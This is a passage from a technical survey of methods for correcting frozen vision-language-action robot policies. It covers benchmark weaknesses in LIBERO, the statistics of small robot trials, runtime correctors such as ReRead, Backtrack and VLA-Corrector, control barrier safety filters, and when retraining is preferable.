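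Fixing the policy's random noise also hides variation without removing it. When Sheng and colleagues did this, three repeats of 100 hammer scenes gave the same outcomes every time, but a different seed would have produced different outcomes. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the choice of this seed noticeably affects measured success. Once an edit changes the robot's path, even the same noise acts on different observations and can change the outcome for reasons unrelated to the edit's purpose. A better placebo in this case would keep the run identical up to the point of the first edit, then draw new noise without editing anything.

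A weak policy has more failures for a correction to fix. COAST's largest gains, for example, came from policies that its developers had stopped training early. Such a policy may fail because it hasn't finished learning a movement. A fully trained policy fails for other reasons, so the same edit may not help it. Breaking even is also harder with a fully trained policy. Abbas and Seraj found failures in a fully trained π0.5 by giving it tasks that were absent from its training data.

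### Tasks the policy already knows

Fully trained policies rarely fail on LIBERO partly because its test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) found that in six of the ten tasks in one suite, the target object is in the same place in all 50 test scenes, less than a millimetre from its position in the training demonstrations. They moved the targets by 4 to 12 cm and kept the placements that another policy could handle. X-VLA then succeeded in 22.1 per cent of runs and π0.5 in 89.5 per cent, though both have standard scores of about 98 per cent.

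In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that OpenVLA and π0 scored above 90 per cent on standard LIBERO but zero when objects were in new positions, while π0.5 still scored 38 per cent on one suite. Policies sometimes reached for an object's usual place even after the researchers had removed the object.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of the tasks one at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of them.

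| Policy | Standard | Camera angle | Robot's starting pose | Instruction wording | Lighting | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |

Editing activations may move the arm into a pose absent from the demonstrations, and the policy then has to continue from there. This is a concern because π0 succeeds in only 6.6 per cent of runs that begin in an unfamiliar pose.

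Newer policies do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports success rates of 96.8 per cent on LIBERO and 80.0 per cent on LIBERO-Plus for a policy that had no extra training on the changed scenes. Ide and colleagues found that LIBERO-Plus adds stray text, such as camera settings, to 84.7 per cent of its instructions. Removing this text raised the success rates of two SmolVLA versions by up to 51.7 percentage points but changed those of eight other policies by at most 8.2 points.

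Tests in familiar scenes can miss harm as well as overstate success. When Ide and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a single task, its standard score stayed at 100 per cent, but its success with the object in new places fell from 93.3 to 34.7 per cent. An activation edit could do similar damage unnoticed. A filter fitted to successful runs might strengthen whatever represents the usual path to the object's usual position, which would help on a standard LIBERO test. Moving the object would show whether the edit helps the robot find it.

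The benchmark's language problem affects comparisons between edits and prompts. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, its success on one suite hardly changed. In such a setting, an edit may beat a reworded instruction only because the policy ignores instructions.

Changing how many actions a policy executes before its next prediction can improve success as much as many editors do. On the suite that Ide and colleagues studied, π0.5 succeeded in 85.7 per cent of standard runs when it executed 50 actions at a time and 98.2 per cent when it executed ten. With moved objects, success rose from 40.2 to 89.5 per cent. Developers should keep this number the same with and without the edit, and should try lowering it before building an editor.

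### Trials on real robots

Hardware trials include effects that simulators leave out or get wrong, such as friction, sensor delays and the editor's computing time. They also reveal dangers that a success rate doesn't measure. Sheng and colleagues point out that a badly timed retreat makes one episode fail in simulation but could cause a collision on a real robot. On one of the placing tasks, their retreat turned more successful runs into failures than a plain re-run did.

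Most such trials are too small to measure modest gains. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a success rate near 50 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of about ±30 points after ten runs and ±10 after 100. COAST's trials are typical, with 15 pairs of runs on each of three tasks. If outcomes differ in 40 per cent of pairs, 45 pairs can reliably detect a difference of about 26 points. That is enough to confirm the 40-point gain reported for COAST, but not a 10-point gain. Detecting a 5-point difference with 626 pairs would take 1,252 runs, or about 50 hours at the four hours per 100 runs that Sandhu and colleagues measured.

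Real robots have no random seed, so the closest equivalent of a placebo is resetting the same scene by hand. Results can still drift. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a trained policy succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, then in 2 of 10 six days later with the ball in the same places. Interleaving edited and unedited runs in random order spreads such changes over both conditions. It also helps if the person who resets the scene and judges the outcome doesn't know which version is running. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a team that works this way, with 50 real runs per task for each policy and condition.

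Sequential tests can reduce testing work because they let developers check the results after every run and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Repeated checks would raise the risk of a false positive in an ordinary test, but sequential tests account for them. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports reductions of up to 70 per cent compared with fixed-size tests, and finds that scoring partial progress distinguishes policies faster than counting only successes. For an activation editor, partial scores would also show whether a failed run got further than before or just failed at a different point.

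## Corrections made outside the activations

An activation editor is worth building only if it outperforms simpler ways of correcting the same frozen policy. These include changing the command after the policy computes it, backing the arm up for another attempt, discarding a stale plan and rewording the instruction. Several of these methods also read the policy's activations and differ from an activation editor only in what they change.

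### ReRead: reading activations, correcting commands

Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ReRead*, start from the idea that a policy can represent a scene correctly and still choose the wrong action. Their corrector reads keys and values, the vectors that an attention layer computes for each token so that other tokens can find it and take information from it. ReRead stores these vectors for the current prediction and the two before it. A five-layer network uses the policy's proposed chunk A₀ to look up what is relevant in this memory M, and outputs a correction R:

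A = A₀ + R(A₀, M)

The network does not take images as input. It is trained to reproduce demonstrated actions, so training requires no failures, rewards or simulator runs. It adds 11.7 milliseconds to a 280-millisecond prediction, or 4.17 per cent.

The policy's squared error splits into two parts. If A* is the demonstrated action and m the best possible prediction of it from A₀ and M, then

E‖A* − A₀‖² = E‖A* − m‖² + E‖m − A₀‖².

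A perfect corrector with this memory would remove all of the second part of the error but none of the first. Fast-WAM, a policy based on a video model, had an error of 19.7 × 10⁻⁴ on held-out demonstrations. Reading the current keys and values reduced the error to 7.6 × 10⁻⁴, and adding the two earlier sets reduced it to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. At least 92 per cent of the error was therefore removable.

This is an offline result, though, and the stored history comes from the demonstrator's path, which reveals much about the next movement. The closed-loop gains are smaller. The table gives success rates in per cent on the 11 hardest of 50 RoboTwin tasks, with 550 runs per entry.

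| Policy | Alone | With ReRead |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA | 50.0 | 73.5 |
| π0.5 | 30.4 | 43.5 |
| Fast-WAM | 73.5 | 81.5 |

Most tasks improved for LingBot-VLA and π0.5. Fast-WAM's gain comes largely from one task, opening a microwave. In a larger test with 200 runs per task, success on that task rose from 45 to 92 per cent. This accounts for about half of the rise in average success over all 50 tasks, from 90.7 to 92.7 per cent. Success at hanging up a mug fell from 62.5 to 49 per cent. ReRead has no gate, so it also changes commands that were fine.

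The most useful ablation removes all keys and values but keeps the network, the training and the robot's joint states. Fast-WAM then succeeded in 75.8 per cent of runs on the hard tasks, so the stored vectors do seem to matter. It is less clear that earlier predictions help on these tasks. Success was 78.5 per cent with none, 78.7 with one, 81.5 with two and 78.4 with four, and differences this small could be chance. Adding a separate image encoder didn't help.

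History helps on a task that Su and colleagues designed to require it. A robot has to pick up a bottle, put it back, open its gripper and return to its starting pose. The scene looks almost the same just before the grasp and just after the bottle is back, so the current image alone isn't enough to determine the next movement. On a real dual-arm robot, Fast-WAM failed all 50 trials and ReRead succeeded in 18 (36 per cent). When Su and colleagues substituted stored vectors from the opposite phase, the corrected action moved about a third of the way towards the wrong movement, which shows that the corrector gets the phase from the policy's past activations.

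It's debatable whether ReRead corrects the policy or replaces part of it. When Su and colleagues added enough noise to double the error of the proposed action, the error of the final action rose by only 12 per cent. The corrector makes little use of the proposal and computes its own action from the stored vectors. With 199 million parameters, it resembles a second action head. Su and colleagues don't report an obvious comparison, fine-tuning the policy's own action layers on the same demonstrations.

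Action residuals performed poorly on drones, where they also had to maintain balance, but an arm's motor controllers make its joints follow a corrected command.

### Backing up after a predicted failure

A simpler system lets the policy try again without changing its decisions. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) trains a small network to predict failure from activations the policy has already computed. When the predicted risk crosses a threshold, the arm reverses its recent movements, and the policy then resumes. The controller, Backtrack, records the arm's actual movements rather than relying on its commands, because an obstacle may have blocked a commanded movement, leaving nothing to reverse. It also replays the gripper commands, so backing up past a grasp opens the gripper.

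Landeg and Tambe tested three policies on LIBERO, with 2,500 runs per suite and condition. They doubled the usual time limit both with and without Backtrack, so extra time doesn't explain the difference.

| Policy | LIBERO-10, alone | With Backtrack | Gain on seeds not used for tuning | Average gain over four suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 7.2 points | 3.4 points |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 0.7 points | 0.8 points |
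| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 7.4 points | 1.7 points |

The gains for SmolVLA and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10 are solid. For π0.5, more than half of the gain disappears on the fresh seeds, and a different retreat rule with a lower threshold reduced success by 1.9 points. The detection rates help explain why the threshold matters. In held-out runs, π0.5 failed 4.9 per cent of the time. At a threshold of 0.99, the detector flagged 80 per cent of these failures and 2.0 per cent of successes. By the same arithmetic as for other gates, backing up helps if the fraction of flagged failures it saves is at least 0.49 times the fraction of flagged successes it ruins. At a threshold of 0.90, the detector flags 96 per cent of failures but also 6.1 per cent of successes, and the required ratio rises to 1.24.

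Backtrack can't put a dropped cup back on the table, and it was tested only in simulation. The tests didn't compare it with retreating at fixed times, so it's unclear how much the failure predictor adds beyond retreating alone.

*RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does not use activations at all. The system samples two action chunks from the same observation and intervenes when they disagree strongly at two consecutive decisions. It then finds a similar moment in a successful demonstration and moves the arm one step towards its position in that demonstration, with a small visual adjustment. On LIBERO-Plus, this raised the success rates of three policies by 3.7 to 8.7 percentage points. Most of the gain for π0.5 came from runs with an unfamiliar starting pose, where success rose from 63.6 to 81.4 per cent. Moving towards a familiar pose suits that problem, but it did little against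 changes in lighting or wording.

### Two systems called VLA-Corrector

Two unrelated systems from 2026 share the name VLA-Corrector. *VLA-Corrector* by Yi Pan and colleagues is designed to shorten the time a robot spends carrying out an action chunk without responding to new images. A network with 40 million parameters predicts how the output of the policy's vision encoder should change after each action. If the direction of the actual change differs enough from the predicted direction for several steps in a row, the robot discards the rest of the chunk.

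The policy then predicts a new chunk with some guidance. If Δ_exp is the expected change in the visual features and Δ_dev the change that occurred, the target direction is

Δ_corr = Δ_exp − Δ_dev.

At each denoising step, the system estimates how the new chunk's first action would change the features and nudges the predicted velocity so that this change aligns more closely with Δ_corr. Although the monitor reads activations, the correction is applied while the action is being sampled.

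On MetaWorld, π0.5 succeeded in 48.7 per cent of runs when it executed long chunks without interruption. Discarding stale chunks raised this to 60.4 per cent, and adding guidance raised it to 64.4. The paper's introduction gives 58.7 per cent for what appears to be the same full system. Without a corrector, π0.5 reached about 64 per cent when it replanned much more often, which required about four times as many predictions. On MetaWorld, the corrector therefore seems to save computation more than it improves the policy's ability.

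A comparison on RoboTwin accounts for computing time. Success was 65.4 per cent with 50-action chunks, 69.4 per cent when the policy replanned after 30 actions, and 73.1 per cent with the corrector, which took as long per step as the 30-action version. About half of the gain thus comes from spending more time on replanning. On a real arm, success over 180 trials rose from 55.6 to 73.3 per cent. The gain was largest, 28 points, when Pan and colleagues moved objects during the task, which is when an old plan is most likely to be wrong.

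*VLA-Corrector*, by Chang Song and colleagues, adds a recovery instruction to the prompt. Its monitor uses coarse image features, joint measurements and past actions, not the policy's activations, to estimate the risk of failure and the stage of the task, such as grasping or placing. The stage determines which recovery instruction the policy receives.

The paper's headline result for standard LIBERO is a rise in success rate from 70.9 to 80.2 per cent. According to its detailed table, those figures apply only when the simulator adds noise to the actions and shifts both the object and the goal. Without disturbances, the success rate rose from 93.7 to 94.1 per cent. On a real robot, it rose from 82.5 to 88.3 per cent, about seven more successes in 120 trials, which could be chance.

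It's also unclear how much the words contribute. During a recovery, the policy replans after three actions instead of five, and each recovery can last up to 100 actions, apparently on top of the normal time limit. A neutral sentence with the same replanning and extra time would be a good control.

### Safety filters on the command

None of these systems guarantees anything about where the robot goes. A control barrier function can, under conditions. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's physical state q that is positive or zero wherever the robot is safe. As *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out, the filter then picks the command u closest to the policy's own command u₀ that satisfies

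dh/dt ≥ −αh(q),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under u, and α is a positive constant.

Suppose a gripper has to stay at least 5 cm from a glass, so h is the distance between them minus 5 cm. h falls as fast as the gripper approaches, so the approach speed can't exceed αh. With α = 10 per second, the gripper may approach at 20 cm/s when h is 2 cm, but only at 1 cm/s when h is 1 mm. Even if the gripper always moves at this limit, h shrinks in proportion to e^(−10t) and never reaches zero, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there whatever the policy commands.

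If the condition has the form a·u ≥ b and the policy's command violates it, the filter outputs

u = u₀ + (b − a·u₀) a/‖a‖².

This is the least-norm formula that Buurmeijer and colleagues apply to activations, used here on a command. But here the vector a comes from the robot's geometry and a model of its motion, and no later network layers can discard or undo the change. The guarantee therefore applies to the real distance to the glass, provided the measurements and the model are correct.

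That proviso is hard to satisfy. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a robot subject to disturbances is guaranteed only to stay within a relaxed version of the safe set. The filter may also have no solution. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study cases where safety requires more than the motors can deliver, as when a fast drone is too close to a wall to brake in time.

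*VLSA* (2025) adds a barrier filter to the output of a VLA. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends the filter from the gripper to the wrist and forearm. A vision-language model identifies the object to avoid, depth cameras locate it, and the system fits an ellipsoid around it and tracks its movement. The filter takes about 2 milliseconds per command.

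In simulation with π0.5, the filter reduced the share of runs in which the robot disturbed the object from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent. Task success hardly changed, at 62.9 per cent without the filter and 61.4 per cent with it. On a real arm, the robot touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

A rate of 27 per cent is far from a guarantee, and better perception would fix only part of the problem. In the condition where the object moved furthest, the rate was 22.4 per cent with camera estimates and still 18.4 per cent when the filter was given the object's exact shape and motion. Agarwal and Raghunathan list other gaps between the theory and the system, including that the filter approximates how the forearm moves and that it lets the policy's command through when it finds no solution.

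The arm also has to complete the task while avoiding the object. With stationary objects, the share of runs in which the arm touched nothing and still failed the task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 per cent with one version of the filter. The filter can block a path, but the frozen policy has to find another one, and the effect of the filter's changes doesn't reach the policy's input until its next prediction.

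Some safety limits are hard to express as distances. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) discusses filters that use a learned model of the scene to prevent spills. One such filter prevented spilling but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes another hybrid, which reads the VLA's internal attention to guide a filter that corrects the command.

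### A failure that no command correction fixed

All these methods assume that the policy can do the task once an obstacle, an error or a stale plan is removed. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) studied a policy that couldn't do its task, an 8-layer student made by compressing Octo, a 12-layer robot policy, and trained to imitate it. On recorded data, the student matched Octo almost exactly in gripper predictions and direction of movement. In a simulated task of putting an eggplant in a basket, Octo succeeded in 40 of 72 runs and the student in none.

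The student often grasped the eggplant but never carried it to the basket. On four difficult starting scenes, its vertical commands were on average 6.7 mm per step lower than the teacher's, and 10.3 mm lower in the last third of the run. This looks ideal for a runtime correction, since adding a few millimetres to each command should lift the arm. Jia tried six offsets from 2 to 20 mm, with 36 runs each. The table shows the number of successes for the smaller offsets.

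| Policy | No offset | 2 mm | 4 mm | 6 mm | 8 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19 | 16 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An offset of 4 mm was enough to halve the teacher's success, but no offset helped the student. Jia then set a minimum for the vertical command from the moment the gripper began to close. The student still grasped the eggplant about as often as before but succeeded in at most 2 of 36 runs, so the low vertical commands were evidently a symptom of a wider problem.

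More training on the original data didn't help either. Replacing half of the training data with 324 successful runs of the teacher, recorded in the same simulator, did help. On scenes absent from these recordings, the retrained student succeeded in 18 of 36 runs and the teacher in 17. A control student trained with the same settings but without the new data succeeded in at most 1 of 36 runs. The new data differ from the old in several ways, including that they use the simulator's images and contain only successful runs, so it's unclear from this experiment which difference mattered.

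Jia tested one policy on one task, and didn't test activation edits or a correction that depends on the situation, as ReRead's does. The results are evidence against constant offsets and simple limits on the command, but weaker evidence on whether the student's activations still contained the information it needed to reach the basket.

### When to retrain instead

I'd still take the case as a warning about retries. Backing up, replanning and ranking the policy's own candidate actions, as in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), all depend on the policy sometimes producing a good action. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Zero successes in 72 runs are compatible with a p of up to about 4 per cent. At that rate, five attempts would produce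 at least one success only 19 per cent of the time.

A small correction makes more sense when the policy nearly succeeds. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) describes cases in which π0.5 approaches an object correctly but grasps a few centimetres too shallowly. Its method turns one sentence from a person watching into a temporary offset on the robot's actions. The offset only has to bring the robot back to a point from which the policy can finish, whereas Jia's student had no such point on the way to the basket.

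Before building a correction, developers can check whether the policy ever succeeds when run from restored simulator states, the method Rogers and colleagues used to find the point of no return. If some continuations succeed, a retry or a well-timed edit could work. If none do, the correction has to supply the skill the policy lacks. CLAE did this for drone formations, but it had to train a second policy with its own reward, which makes retraining the original policy a serious alternative.

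Retraining is also easier to justify when the usual reasons for freezing a policy don't apply. Jia had the weights, the old training data and a working teacher, and kept half of the old data in the retraining set. But a barrier filter, unlike retraining, can immediately account for a hazard that appears only at runtime, such as a glass left on the table.

None of these studies compares its method with an activation editor on the same policy and tasks, so their success rates can't rank the approaches. Their requirements are easier to compare:

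| Approach | Access to the policy | Data or simulator needed beforehand | State estimates needed while running | What it can change | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector or conceptor filter | Weights and running code | Usually contrasting runs, such as successes and failures | None | Activations along chosen directions | Nothing |
| Least-norm edit | Weights and running code | Recordings with known values of the quantity | None; a probe supplies the estimate | Quantities that a probe can read | The probe's estimate is in range at the edited layer |
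| CLAE | Weights and running code | Simulator and reward | Task measurements, such as teammates' positions | Behaviour, using skills in the later layers | Limits on each edited feature, none on the flight |
| ReRead | Weights and running code | Demonstrations | Joint angles | The whole command | Nothing |
| Backtrack | Weights and running code | Thousands of runs labelled as success or failure | The arm's recent positions | Where the next attempt starts | Nothing |
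| VLA-Corrector, Pan and colleagues | Weights and running code | Demonstrations | None | When the policy replans, and in which direction | Nothing |
| VLA-Corrector, Song and colleagues | Text input | 120 runs with labels from the simulator's state | Joint measurements | The instruction | Nothing |
| Barrier filter | Commands only | None for a known geometry | Positions and shapes of robot and hazards, and a model of motion | Commands that would break a stated limit | The robot stays in the safe set if the estimates and model are exact and a solution exists |
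| Retraining on successful runs | Weights and training code | Successful runs, for example from a teacher | None | The whole policy | Nothing, and earlier tests need repeating |
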